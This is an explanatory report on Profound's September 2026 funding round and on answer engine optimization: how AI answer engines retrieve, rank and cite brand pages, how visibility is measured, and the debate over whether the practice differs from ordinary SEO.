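# Profound's $180 million funding round and the business of brand visibility in AI answers

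## The funding round of September 2026 and how AI answers name brands

Profound is a New York company whose software shows brands how often AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity mention them and how they are described, and helps them change the result. On 15 September 2026 it raised $180 million from venture capital funds at a valuation of $1.8 billion. Its business depends on a change in how people look things up. Instead of choosing from a search engine's list of links, they can read a few paragraphs from an answer engine, a system that answers questions in prose, often after searching the web. Those paragraphs name some companies but not their competitors, and Profound's customers want to be named.

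### The deal and the rounds before it

The September round was a Series D. Startups letter their funding rounds in order after a small first one, called the seed round. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility* that Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins, two long-established American venture firms, co-led the round. AlleyWatch (2026), which tracks New York startups, listed Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as participants. Everything PR News' *Profound Valuation* (2026), a trade page that draws on the company's press release, adds three smaller investors: Saga Ventures, Evantic and South Park Commons.

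All seven funds already owned part of Profound. Everything PR News takes this as the clearest good sign in the company's record, since each fund paid a higher price than before. The funds have seen the accounts, which gives their decision some weight. But a fund that already holds shares also gains on paper when the price rises, so an outside lead investor would have been a more independent judge of the price.

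A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors paid for their share. Startups usually quote it post-money, which means that it includes the cash just invested. If Profound did so, the $180 million bought a tenth of the company. The valuation rose 80 percent in less than seven months, from $1 billion in February to $1.8 billion, but part of that rise is the new cash. Without the new cash, the valuation rose 62 percent, to $1.62 billion.

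| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $3.5 million | Khosla Ventures | Undisclosed | $3.5 million |
| Series A | June 2025 | $20 million | Kleiner Perkins | Undisclosed | $23.5 million |
| Series B | August 2025 | $35 million | Sequoia Capital | Undisclosed | $58.5 million |
| Series C | February 2026 | $96 million | Lightspeed | $1 billion | $154.5 million |
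| Series D | September 2026 | $180 million | Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins | $1.8 billion | $334.5 million |

Profound's early rounds were small, and the middle ones came quickly. Sacra's company profile, *Profound*, dates the seed round to August 2024. The founders' announcement, *Profound closes $3.5 million seed round to pioneer AI Optimization* (Cadwallader and Babbs), thanks Khosla, Saga and South Park Commons without naming a lead investor. *Where marketing happens in the age of AI* (Agarwal, 2026), written for South Park Commons, says Khosla led the round. Profound's *$20M to pioneer Answer Engine Optimization* lists NVentures, Nvidia's venture arm, among the Series A backers. Kleiner Perkins published its reasons for investing on 18 June 2025 in *Profound* (Fushman, 2025), a note by the partner who took a board seat. Sequoia's Series B followed less than eight weeks later.

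Profound's five announced rounds add up to $334.5 million, but Stanciuc gives the total as "more than $335M" and AlleyWatch as $335 million. In August 2025 Profound (2025) reported total funding of $58.5 million, exactly the sum of its first three rounds. Six months later, when the sum was $154.5 million, Profound (2026) announced "more than $155 million". The discrepancy seems to start there, since adding the new $180 million to $155 million gives the $335 million reported in September. Half a million dollars of unannounced investment would also explain it. Stanciuc also writes that the two lead investors have led three of the company's four rounds, a count that leaves out the seed.

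James Cadwallader and Dylan Babbs founded Profound in 2024. Cadwallader is chief executive, and Babbs is chief technology officer, according to Lightspeed's *Profound*. *Profound raises $35M as Sequoia backs its ambitious bid* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Cadwallader had earlier started Kyra, an influencer marketing firm, and that Babbs had been a software engineer at Uber. They met at South Park Commons, a community for people between ventures and an early-stage fund. Agarwal, who co-founded South Park Commons, recalls backing the pair before they had the idea for Profound and says that the first thing they tried failed when they took it to customers. Cadwallader told Goldman that the second idea grew out of an obsession with Perplexity, an answer engine, in early 2024. The product seems to have launched late that summer, since the company's 18-month anniversary fell on the day after the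 release of 24 February 2026, according to that release.

### From a question to a brand name

An answer engine can come up with a brand's name in two ways, and most answers to shopping questions mix them.

One way an answer engine can come to name a brand is through training. The engine is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings in the model but does not store the pages for it to look up later. If a luggage maker's name often appeared in that text near words like "carry-on" and "durable", the name becomes a likely continuation when somebody asks about durable carry-ons, and the model can produce it without searching. This recall covers only text the developer had gathered by a certain date, so a suitcase that went on sale last month is missing from it,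 and a price may be years old. The engine also has no source page to link to for a name produced this way.

The other way is retrieval, in which an answer engine fetches web pages before writing its answer. Suppose a shopper types, "What's a good carry-on suitcase under $200 for weekly work trips?" The brands in this example are invented and the details vary between engines, but the order of events is typical.

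The software first determines whether to search. Some products search for nearly every question. In others, the language model produces either an answer or a request to a search tool. A question with a price limit and products that change every season usually triggers a search, while one about the boiling point of water rarely needs it. Without a search, the shopper gets whichever luggage brands were most prominent in the training text.

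The model then usually turns the shopper's sentence into several shorter search queries, perhaps "best carry-on suitcase under $200", "most durable carry-on business travel review" and "carry-on size limits US airlines". The shopper normally never looks at these queries, and neither does the luggage maker, whose page has to match them instead of the shopper's original wording.

Each query runs against an index, a searchable copy of a large part of the web. The company behind the answer engine may own the index or pay another search company for access. The index returns a few dozen candidate pages. Some contain the same words as the query, while others are similar in meaning. To find pages with similar meaning, the software represents the query and each page as long lists of numbers and looks for lists that are close together, so a search for "carry-on suitcase" can return a page about "cabin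 luggage".

The engine then ranks the candidates by relevance to the query, and perhaps also by the freshness of the page or the reputation of the site. The companies do not publish their full ranking criteria. Because text takes time and money to process, the engine passes only the top few pages to the model, and often only extracts from those. Suppose it passes on four. One is a magazine's test of twenty suitcases, which puts a brand called Halden first and Corvey second. Another is a forum thread in which management consultants praise Halden's wheels. The third is Corvey's own product page, with a price of $179. The last is a guide to airline size limits on the website of Tessary, a third luggage maker. A glowing review of Tessary's own suitcase ranked fifteenth, so the model never receives it.

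The model then writes an answer using the shopper's question, the four extracts, some standing instructions from the company that runs the engine, and what it learned in training. The answer recommends Halden for durability and Corvey as the cheaper choice, gives the size limit that most airlines apply, and adds that Marrick is a popular alternative. None of the four pages mentions Marrick; that name came from the model's training.

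Last, the engine attaches its sources. In some systems the model inserts a source marker as it writes each sentence, while in others a separate program compares the finished sentences with the extracts and adds links where they seem to match. Either method can put a link beside a sentence that the linked page doesn't support. The answer here has four links: two to the magazine (one for Halden, one for Corvey), one to Corvey's page for the price, and one to Tessary's guide for the size limit. The forum thread gets no link, although it may well have helped put Halden first.

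### Mentions, citations and how to count them

The suitcase answer treats the four luggage makers differently, and the trade describes the difference in terms of mentions and citations. A brand gets a mention when its name appears in an answer, with or without a link. A citation is a link or reference in an answer to a web page given as its source. Halden is mentioned but not cited, since the links that support it go to a magazine. Tessary is cited but not mentioned, because the engine used its work on airline rules and recommended its competitors. Corvey is both mentioned and cited. Marrick is mentioned without any supporting source.

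Whether a company should want a mention or a citation depends on what it sells. A luggage maker mostly cares about the mention, because a shopper who reads "Halden" can buy a Halden anywhere. A magazine funded by advertising needs the citation, because it earns nothing from a reader who doesn't follow the link.

Citation share is one website's citations divided by all citations in a stated set of answers. In the suitcase answer, the magazine has two of the four citations, or 50 percent, and Corvey's site has 25 percent. A prompt is the question or request that a user types, and a run is one submission of that prompt, which gives one answer. The visibility rate is the share of repeated runs, over a stated set of prompts, in which the answer mentions a brand. If somebody submits the suitcase prompt twenty times and Halden's name appears in seventeen of the answers, its visibility rate for that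 prompt is 85 percent. The rate counts every answer that mentions the brand equally, regardless of tone. An answer that warned the shopper about Halden's zips would count as much as one that praised its wheels, so software of this kind usually reports sentiment separately.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Twenty runs are useful because the answers vary, and one reason they vary is how a language model writes. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one, partly at random. If the model has written "The best choice is the" and gives Halden a probability of 50 percent, Corvey 30 and Marrick 20, about one run in five will recommend Marrick and go on to give reasons that suit it. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

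Engineers can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 Halden's chance rises from 50 to about 66 percent and Marrick's falls from 20 to about 11. As T approaches zero, the model should in theory pick the most likely option every time, but in practice small rounding differences in the hardware can change the result when the top probabilities are close.

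A brand's visibility rate also depends on how many brands each answer names. At T = 1, if each answer names two of the three brands, drawn one after the other, Marrick comes first in only 20 percent of runs but appears in about 49 percent. So a brand can have a visibility rate near one half even if it seldom comes first.

Retrieval adds further variation. The model may word its search queries differently on a second run and so retrieve different pages. The search index also changes as websites publish, edit and delete pages. Many engines use the user's location, earlier messages in the conversation, or stored facts about the user, so two shoppers who enter identical prompts may get different answers. The company that runs an engine also occasionally replaces the model, which can change all of its answers at once.

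The gap between engines is wider still, if Profound's account is right. Lazarus (2026), in *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million*, reported two results of the company's internal research: up to 90 percent of the pages cited in answers may be replaced over time, and different models' sources overlap little. Cadwallader had told Goldman much the same six months earlier, describing "huge differences across models" that shift by the week or the month. Both statements fit the mechanism. Still, "up to 90 percent" is a maximum and gives little indication of the typical change, and a company that sells continuous monitoring has an incentive to stress how quickly answers change.

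### Search engine optimization and answer engine optimization

Companies have tried to influence what people find online for as long as there have been search engines. Search engine optimization, or SEO, is work to make a website rank higher in a search engine's list of links. Its practitioners make sure the search engine's software can read every page, write pages around the phrases customers type, and try to get other sites to link to theirs, since search engines have long treated links as a sign of quality. Success is easy to see because the page moves up the list and more people click on it.

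Answer engine optimization, or AEO, is work to make answer engines mention, cite or recommend a brand. Research papers often call answer engines "generative engines" and the same work generative engine optimization, or GEO. Profound, in a definition published alongside the seed announcement by Cadwallader and Babbs, describes AEO more modestly as ensuring that a brand is "accurately represented in AI-generated responses". Customers do pay partly for accuracy, since an engine that quotes last year's price harms a company. But most of them presumably also want to appear more often, and an answer can be accurate without naming them.

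The work is mostly publishing. According to Goldman, the software may recommend writing new pages, reworking old ones, posting on social media, or approaching the media outlets that influence the answers. In the suitcase example, Tessary might try to get its product into the magazine's next test, or rewrite its size guide so that the extract that reaches the model also describes a Tessary suitcase. Both moves aim to influence retrieval, where a new page can take effect as soon as the index picks it up. Influencing training is much slower, because a brand would have to be widely written about before the developer gathers the text for the next model, and then wait for that model's release.

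How far AEO differs from SEO is disputed, and the way AI answers are produced partly supports each side. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Profound*, which explains the firm's Series B investment, contrasts a search engine's ranked links with the "single, authoritative, probabilistic response" of an AI assistant, based on what the assistant "knows" about a brand. That describes an answer from training well enough, but it omits the ranked list that an engine works through, unseen by the user, whenever it searches first. Agarwal goes further, writing that a brand is either in the one answer or does not exist, with no links and no advertising slots. But an answer to a shopping question often names several brands and links to several pages, and Everything PR News reports that Profound itself now offers a tool for managing ads on AI search platforms.

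Profound and its investors argue that answer engines have created a new kind of marketing that needs its own tools and will get its own budgets. Sceptics reply that when an engine finds and ranks web pages before it writes, the methods search specialists have used for decades will still work, so answer engine optimization (AEO) is mostly SEO at a higher price. Other critics object to the aim itself, because they think people have less reason to trust AI answers as companies get better at getting their names into them.

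## The case made by Profound and its investors

The fullest argument that AI answers call for a new kind of marketing comes from Cadwallader and three of Profound's investors, Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed and Kleiner Perkins, all of whom gain if others believe it. Anas Biad, a Sequoia partner, sits on Profound's board, according to the company's Series B announcement. The investors mostly published their reasons when they announced an investment, but Kleiner Perkins also did so between rounds. Three months before the firm co-led the Series D, Cheng (2026) wrote in *Meet Profound* that the team was building "a history-making company".

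### Why the investors think every brand will need it

The case for Profound begins with what Sachin Patel, a Lightspeed partner, described to Lazarus as a "massive migration" of consumers' attention from search engines to answer engines. The direction is clear enough, but the figures that Profound and its investors cited leave the size of the move uncertain. In June 2025 Fushman, writing for Kleiner Perkins, gave ChatGPT a billion weekly users. In August Profound put the number at 700 million. It also said, without naming a source, that more than 60 percent of consumers start product research with an AI assistant. On the same day Goldman cited a Wall Street Journal figure that chatbots accounted for more than 5 percent of desktop search traffic in the United States, up from 1.3 percent in early 2024. The two percentages measure different things, since someone who asks an assistant about a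 fridge may use a search engine for everything else. Still, the traffic figure indicates that searching with chatbots was a minority habit in mid-2025, though it was growing fast.

Lightspeed prefers a figure from the web-traffic firm SimilarWeb, which reports that 56 percent of Google searches end without a click when Google shows an AI Overview, a written summary above its links. The figure would be more useful alongside the rate for searches without a summary, since many people found what they needed on the results page before AI Overviews existed.

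Cadwallader describes the change differently in Sequoia Capital's *From SEO to Agent-Led Growth*, a podcast interview with Sequoia's Sonya Huang. He argues that the web still exists, but its visitor is now an agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps for someone. That person reads what the agent writes after it has read the websites.

The investors conclude from this that a brand missing from the answer loses more than a visit. Lightspeed argues that when an agent both searches and buys, "there is no second chance to win that customer". Cadwallader, in the Series B announcement, warned that absent brands are "invisible to billions of consumers". Lightspeed's argument, unlike Cadwallader's, applies only when the agent makes the purchase. A missing brand loses less when a person decides. The shopper who asked about carry-on suitcases received three brand names and four links,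 and could have asked a follow-up question or bought from a fourth company they already liked. Cadwallader expects the effect to vary. He told Huang that people rely on AI most for purchases that take research, such as cars and consumer electronics.

Marketing teams already have tools that report a website's rank in search results, the visits that follow, and the other sites that link to it. Sequoia Capital argues that these signals now carry less weight, and none of them records what an AI engine writes about a company. The investors are right on that last point. Lightspeed also cites an unnamed company that dominated ordinary search for one of its main product categories, then found that its presence in AI answers was 3 percent. A high search rank therefore doesn't guarantee mentions in AI answers, though a single case chosen by an investor can't show how common the gap is. The argument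 also doesn't rule out the makers of the older tools adding the same measurement.

Cadwallader gives search engine optimization (SEO) more credit than his investors do. He told Lazarus that Profound's business rests "on the shoulders of SEO", and told Huang that ranking in the search index still matters and that the methods are "very similar levers". The difference, in his account, is that AI programs read many more pages than people, who give nearly all their attention to the top four or five links. When he asked ChatGPT to find a showerhead for his apartment, it used 65 web pages. Huang replied that she had probably gone through 65 herself. If his example is typical, pages that hardly anyone opened can now affect a sale, and brands have a reason to publish narrow, factual material for programs to read. He told Goldman that brands were using Profound to write what "humans would probably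 find boring".

One showerhead recommendation is weak evidence, and Cadwallader didn't say how many of the 65 pages affected it. He also told Huang that models favour articles that have already compared the options, because the models then don't have to make the comparison. That is hard to reconcile with his description of a reader with "infinite bandwidth".

TBPN Digest's *Profound raises $96M Series C at $1B valuation* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Cadwallader predicted that answer engines would stay fragmented, so brands would have to manage their presence on each. If one engine instead came to dominate as Google dominated search, brands could concentrate on it, and its owner could sell them the statistics. Cadwallader told Huang that Google's Gemini leans on YouTube, which Google also owns, while ChatGPT draws on Reddit for consumer questions and LinkedIn for business ones.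 Claude, Anthropic's model, used to answer mostly from its training and now searches the web more. Patel wants Profound to be the "system of record" across these engines, the one place where marketers keep the figures they trust. Profound can observe in its data how the engines differ, but it can only forecast that the differences will last, and its independence partly depends on their lasting.

The most ambitious claim is that AI agents will soon buy products for people. In June 2025 Fushman expected AI to act for consumers "in the near future". Two months later Profound wrote that agents would eventually purchase products and even use them. In Profound's Series C release in February 2026, Cadwallader described an "agent-to-agent dynamic" in which a shopper's agent compares products and buys, while the brand's agent works on the other side. He had already told Goldman that purchases inside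 assistants could threaten even Amazon. None of these statements includes a figure for purchases that agents make today. Cadwallader's best example comes from programming. A developer who asks Claude to build an application may let it choose the database, and a database company then wins or loses a customer without any person comparing the options.

Cadwallader agrees that people will want agents that judge products purely on merit, but he argues that marketers will still have to supply facts those agents lack. A shoe company launching a new running shoe knows things about it that appear nowhere online, and the marketer's job is to publish them. TBPN Digest recounts another of his examples, in which answer engines were making false statements about federal deposit insurance at a neobank (an online bank). The error came from a blog, some Reddit posts and YouTube videos, and the remedy was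 to get the sources corrected, comment on Reddit and publish an authoritative page. Such corrections benefit everyone except perhaps the bank's competitors, but the public doesn't benefit in the same way when a brand tries to appear ahead of an equally good competitor.

If people read AI answers and older tools can't show them, there is a market for a measuring tool, and if the engines remain different from one another, an independent company has a better chance of supplying it. Sequoia goes much further, concluding that "every company will need Profound to remain competitive." For that to be true, companies must lose real sales when AI answers leave them out, they must be able to change those answers, and Profound must do the job better than cheaper suppliers. Biad told Goldman that Sequoia's big bet was on the two founders, whose speed had impressed the firm.

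### One brand's month with the product

Suppose Profound signs up Tessary, the invented luggage maker whose size guide was cited in an AI answer that didn't mention the brand. The steps that follow are Profound's, but Tessary's results are made up.

The marketing team starts by entering the company's name, its competitors and the topics it cares about, such as carry-ons or business travel. For each topic, Profound suggests prompts from its own dataset of what people ask, which it says comes from consumer panels, and the team can write others. These "visibility prompts" are questions a shopper might type, used to test whether AI answers mention Tessary. The software also generates "sentiment prompts", such as "Evaluate Tessary on durability", which always name the brand. Both types count towards the customer's limit.

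Profound then submits every prompt to every chosen engine once a day. Customers can't order an extra run, according to Profound's glossary, and a new prompt takes a day or two to produce its first results. With 200 visibility prompts on four engines, Tessary collects 800 answers a day, or 24,000 in a 30-day month.

Next the software has to find the brands in those answers. The same brand may appear as "Tessary", "Tessary Luggage" or "Tessary Bags", and counting these as three companies would understate how often it is mentioned. According to Profound's *Answer Engine Insights settings*, the software groups such names by looking for identical text, then near matches, and finally by having a language model review the result.

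The main measures are simple fractions. Profound's name for the visibility rate is "visibility score".

| Measure | Calculation | Tessary's first month |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility rate | Answers that mention the brand, divided by all answers | 1,440 of 24,000, or 6% |
| Share of voice | Answers that mention the brand, divided by all mentions of any brand | 1,440 of 72,000, or 2% |
| Citation share | Citations of the brand's website, divided by all citations | 2,880 of 96,000, or 3% |
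| Sentiment score | Positive points about the brand, divided by all positive and negative points | 1,400 of 2,000, or 70% |

Profound's *Answer Engine Insights Overview* gives the formula for share of voice, which can change when the visibility rate does not. If engines began listing six suitcases per answer instead of three, Tessary could appear as often as before while its share of voice halved. The sentiment score also needs careful reading, because the sentiment prompts name Tessary and the engines therefore have to discuss it. The company can score well for tone even if it hardly ever comes up when shoppers ask for a suitcase.

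The team can then split the results by engine and country and compare them with competitors'. Tessary appears in 12 percent of answers from one engine and 4 percent from each of the other three. The team also sees which pages the engines cite, and Profound's *Interpret Answer Engine Insights* lists the categories the software sorts them into. Tessary's size guide is "owned", Corvey's product page is "competition", and the magazine's suitcase test, the most cited page, is "earned media", meaning a publication whose editor a marketer could approach. Other categories cover social platforms, press-release services and public institutions.

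Another part of the product, Agent Analytics, logs visits to Tessary's own website by AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. In July 2026, Profound added a feature called Pages, which shows each page's citations, crawler visits and technical condition together (Profound, 2026). It also shows the page as a crawler receives it. That could matter if a suitcase's dimensions load only after a visitor clicks a tab, since a crawler may never receive them. A crawler's visit doesn't prove that the engine used the page in an answer.

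Before 2026, customers often exported the data and did the work in other software. Profound says this is why it built Profound Agents, which it released in February. An Agent is a sequence of steps, some performed by a language model, that a customer can set up once and run again. Profound's *Two core beliefs* includes a sample request in ordinary English: find the ten most cited pages that mention the brand, excluding its own, draft an email to each publication, and leave the drafts in a Slack channel for review. The software turns the request into steps that the customer can edit individually.

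Tessary's marketing manager uses one Agent to draft a letter offering the magazine a suitcase for its next test. A second Agent rewrites the size guide's passage on cabin limits to include the dimensions of Tessary's carry-on. The manager corrects a measurement, approves the text, and has the Agent publish it through Drupal, a widely used website management system. FactCheck, a feature that looks for false claims about a brand, finds that one engine lists Tessary's ten-year warranty as two years. It also identifies an old page on a retailer's site with the same mistake, and the manager writes to the retailer.

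A month later the log shows that crawlers have fetched the new guide, and Tessary's visibility rate has risen from 6 to 9 percent. The software can display the rise beside the finished project, but the project may not have caused it. One of the engines may have changed its model that month, or the magazine may have published a test that happened to include Tessary.

### Products and plans announced in 2026

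Lightspeed calls the measurements Profound's "wedge", the product that gets it into a company, and says that Agents excited it most. The firm argues that older marketing software showed people data and left the work to them, while Profound can do much of the work itself. That would make for a much larger business. *Two core beliefs* says that Profound started from the beliefs that every brand would care how AI talks about it and that every marketer would use AI to do better work, faster. The second belief would hold even if nobody asked ChatGPT about products. It points towards general marketing software, where Profound would face many more competitors. Cadwallader told Goldman that his inspiration was Salesforce, which became a giant by selling companies software over the internet.

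Aim, which Profound (2026) announced on 2 July, runs continuously in the background, whereas Agents, as first sold, ran when somebody started them. Aim monitors changes in a brand's visibility, tone and accuracy, picks the ones that seem most worth acting on, writes a brief with a list of tasks, and passes the tasks to Agents once a marketer approves. It then tracks whether the chosen measure improves. For Tessary, Aim might find that Halden had become more visible in answers about business travel, identify a newly cited review as the likely reason, and propose approaching the reviewer. Profound had earlier described background agents that would check a competitor's website and draft a response to anything new.

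Profound introduced AI Marketer and Context Manager alongside its Series D in September. Everything PR News describes AI Marketer as an agent that scans a brand's data, analyses AI answers and sends smaller agents to do the work. This is close to what Aim already did. Profound had called Aim the first "AI Marketer" for AI search in its July announcement, and in August Profound (2026) was calling it "your AI Marketer". So the September product looks more like an extension of Aim than a separate product. Context Manager keeps a customer's description of its brand current, so that Agents don't draft new pages from outdated positioning.

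Ads Studio extends the product to paid placements in ChatGPT. Martechvibe's *Profound Launches Ads Studio for AI Search Advertising* describes its two new measures. Paid share of voice compares how often ads from a brand and its competitors appear in conversations that contain advertising. A relevance score rates how well an ad suits the user, the user's intent and the subject of the conversation. A brand could combine these with its ordinary visibility figures and spend less on topics where engines already mention it for free. In late June the product was still an invitation-only test. Profound's *Ads Studio design partnership program* asked each participant to aim for $100,000 of ChatGPT advertising over about three months. Profound took no cut of that money, so the test was a way to gather customers and data before earning income.

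Profound also plans to spend part of the new $180 million on an applied AI lab in New York and San Francisco. According to Everything PR News, the lab studies how well the leading AI models do marketing work and is building a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing them. The benchmark will test whether a model can understand a business, weigh conflicting signals from a market and produce good marketing work. The lab also plans to post-train models for marketing, which means training existing models further on marketing tasks.

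Marketing work is harder to mark than arithmetic, and a company that both builds the test and trains some of the models has an interest in the scores. The results would be more convincing if outside experts marked the work without knowing which model wrote it. Profound's descriptions of its existing technology also call for caution. In its product notes of 10 July, Profound says that Aim was "trained from scratch" on its data, which in machine learning would normally mean building a new model. In its announcement eight days earlier, it described a "harness", the software around a model that supplies it with data and tools. Profound was still only planning post-training in September, so "harness" seems the more likely description.

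### What the customer counts show

In February 2026, Profound reported more than 700 enterprise customers, including over 10 percent of the Fortune 500. In September, it reported more than 1,000 enterprise brands and about a third of the Fortune 100. Everything PR News notes that no one has independently audited the September figures.

Profound's reported customer count grew by 43 percent in less than seven months. That was slightly more than in the previous half-year, when it rose from over 500 organizations to over 700. But Profound counted "enterprises" in February and "enterprise brands" in September. The Estée Lauder Companies, a customer it names, owns many brands, including Clinique and MAC. If Profound counts such brands separately, its total can rise without any new company signing up.

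The switch from the Fortune 500 to the Fortune 100 makes growth among the largest companies impossible to work out. Ten percent of the Fortune 500 is 50 companies, and a third of the Fortune 100 is about 33, all of which are also in the Fortune 500. Profound could therefore have gained no large companies between the two reports, or dozens. Cadwallader told Huang that the share of the Fortune 500 was "close to 12 percent", or nearly 60 companies, yet in November Everything-PR's *James Cadwallader* (2026) still put it at about 10 percent.

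Even so, the counts are good evidence that large companies want to know how they appear in AI answers. Such companies usually put new software through security and purchasing reviews, so a third of the Fortune 100 is unlikely to have signed up casually. Interest has also spread beyond the technology firms that tend to try new tools first. Cadwallader said that demand came mainly from software companies at first, and the customers Profound now names include Walmart, Comcast and Royal Bank of Canada.

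The customer total doesn't show how much these companies value the information. Profound quotes each enterprise customer a price, as Everything-PR's *Profound vs Peec AI* (2026) points out, while its competitor Peec AI publishes prices starting at $95 a month. A retailer with a small contract for one team and a bank with a company-wide contract each count as one customer. The total also leaves out renewals, which matter a great deal for a product this new. Lightspeed writes that most customers find their first look at their AI visibility "a wake-up call". A marketing director might sensibly respond by buying a year's access, then cancel after learning that AI answers bring in few customers.

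Regular use would be stronger evidence than a signed contract. In February Profound said that over 500 customers used its Agents every day, which would be about 70 percent of its customers at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Profound raises $96M at $1B valuation for AI discovery monitoring platform* (2026) reported that Agents became generally available only on the day Profound made this claim, so the figure must describe customers with early access. Profound didn't say whether it counted customers whose Agents ran automatically with nobody reading the results.

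## The case that this is ordinary search optimization

Many search specialists accept that companies should care how AI answers describe them, but see little new in the work. They argue that before a page can be used in an answer, a crawler has to fetch it, an index has to hold it, and it has to rank near the top for some query. Search engine optimization (SEO) has dealt with each of those steps for decades. Tessary's own suitcase review ranked fifteenth, and an SEO consultant would call that a ranking problem whether or not an AI used the search results.

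The argument also covers much of the work outside a company's own website. Tessary wants a place in the magazine's suitcase test, and SEO consultants have long sought links from magazines. Research gives this view some support. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that the most reproducible influences on an answer are a page's relevance to the topic and its position among the pages the model receives, both of which SEO has always worked on.

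### What Google and Microsoft tell website owners

Google's written guidance takes the same position. In August 2025, Google's *AI features and your website* told site owners that they needed no special optimization to appear in AI Overviews or in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. On 15 May 2026, Google (2026) announced a longer guide meant to correct "misconceptions" about AEO and GEO. The guide explains that AI Overviews and AI Mode both use Google's core ranking systems to fetch pages from its ordinary search index. To appear in either one, a page must be eligible to appear in normal results with a text snippet.

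According to the guide, site owners can ignore several popular techniques: adding special files for AI programs, cutting pages into small pieces, writing in a style meant for machines, and adding extra markup. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Says AI Optimization Is Just SEO* quotes Google's conclusion that optimizing for AI search is "thus still SEO".

Google's search staff had been making this argument for months. PPC Land's *Google's new guide for AI search* recounts John Mueller's warning in August 2025 that aggressive promotion of the new acronyms might be a sign of spam. In January 2026, his colleague Danny Sullivan advised against splitting articles into small chunks for language models. Gary Illyes and Cherry Prommawin, also of Google, told a conference that AEO and GEO need no separate framework, according to Search Engine Journal.

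Some established practitioners welcomed the guide. In *Google Confirmed It*, posted three days after the guide, Hartzer (2026) declared that GEO and AEO "Are Still Just SEO". PPC Land points to earlier scares over mobile pages, voice search and social media, each of which produced specialist advice that mostly proved unnecessary. But the guide covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google can't speak for ChatGPT or Claude, a limit that Practical Ecommerce noted and the more triumphant readings overlook.

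Google knows how its own systems fetch pages, so its description is hard to dismiss. But it also has to counter any trick that spreads, so it would have reason to discourage special tactics even if a few of them worked. Consultants who welcome the guide have an interest in its advice too, since they generally sell SEO.

Microsoft, which runs the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant, gives a different account in its post *Evolving role of the index*, subtitled "Same Foundations. Different Optimization Problems." A search engine picks pages for a person to visit, while "grounding", Microsoft's word for supplying an AI system with evidence from the web, means picking facts that can support an answer. Grounding also runs in a loop of searching, reading the results and searching again. When the post appeared in May 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs.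 Grounding Indexing* (2026) said Microsoft's message seemed very different from Google's.

Bing's guidelines for website owners now mention GEO by name. Search Engine Journal reports that they recommend covering one topic per page, putting the essential information near the top, stating facts outright, and using consistent names for companies and products. A good editor would ask for most of this anyway, though it seems to conflict with Google's assurance that nobody needs to write differently for AI.

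Microsoft's advertising arm went further in a January 2026 guide for retailers, contrasting SEO, which "focused on clicks", with AEO and GEO, which now "determine visibility", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Releases Guide To AEO & GEO* (2026). Yet PPC Land's *Microsoft shows marketers how AI search actually picks brands to recommend* reports that Microsoft still expects sites to rank well before an AI system can find and recommend them. Microsoft also has an interest in treating grounding as a separate field, since it supplies the service to other companies. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, writes in *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* that the service powers "nearly every major AI assistant".

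Whether marketers treat AEO as ordinary search optimization can affect whether they break Google's rules. Google warns that creating a separate page for every way people might phrase a question violates its spam policy if the main purpose is to influence rankings or AI responses. AEO software makes this easy, because a marketer can find a hundred prompts whose answers leave the brand out, then have an AI system draft a page for each. Cadwallader's advice to publish facts that people would find boring doesn't require this, but a customer in a hurry could end up doing it.

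### How often AI answers cite top-ranked pages

If visibility in AI answers depended almost entirely on ranking well in search, AI answers should mostly cite pages that rank well. An early figure fitted that prediction. PPC Land cites a July 2025 study by the marketing agency Brainlabs, which found that 96 percent of the links in AI Overviews came from websites already in Google's top ten results.

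*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a larger study, found much less overlap. It collected 7,583 AI Overviews from 55,393 trending Google searches made between 13 March and 21 April 2026. On average, 31.5 percent of the websites an Overview cited appeared among the top five results for the same search, and 48.0 percent among the top ten. The share rose to 70.2 percent across the whole first page, but those pages had about 32 links each.

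Google may have changed its system in the months between the two studies, which surely used different searches. Xu and colleagues published their code and data, so their figure is preferable. It is less useful to retailers, however, because over half of the searches concerned sports and only 158 concerned shopping, of which 23 produced an AI Overview. The study also matched websites rather than individual pages, so an Overview that cited one page of a newspaper would count as a match even if the search results listed a different one. The overlap between individual pages is probably lower.

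Medical questions give a similar result. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compares Google's top five results with the sources in its AI Overviews and finds that the Overviews cited 44.4 percent of those results. Only about 27 percent of the Overviews' citations went to a page in the top five. Both percentages are based on the same 6,412 shared pages, but the second is lower because the Overviews cited many more sources than there were top-five results.

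Other researchers use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of ten pages with three in common contain 17 different pages, so they score 3/17, or about 0.18. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), Grossman and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through three Google products (Search, AI Overviews and Gemini), and the average similarity of their sources was below 0.2.

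Chen and colleagues (2025) also compared the kinds of sources that Google and AI search engines use, across industries, languages and rewordings of the same question. According to *User First Intelligence*'s summary, the AI engines favoured earned coverage, such as third-party reviews and articles, over brands' own pages and social media, while Google did not. That would make the magazine's test more valuable to Tessary, and Tessary's own product page less so. An SEO consultant hopes the magazine will link to Tessary's site, but a favourable paragraph without a link could still get the brand into an AI answer.

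### How often different engines cite the same pages

The SEO view predicts that engines should agree with one another fairly well if they rank pages by similar standards. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, tested this with 15 commercial prompts on four live engines: ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity. On 6 June 2026 they gave 589 citations to 528 different pages on 356 websites. Some engines had no results for some prompts, which left 73 pairs of source lists to compare.

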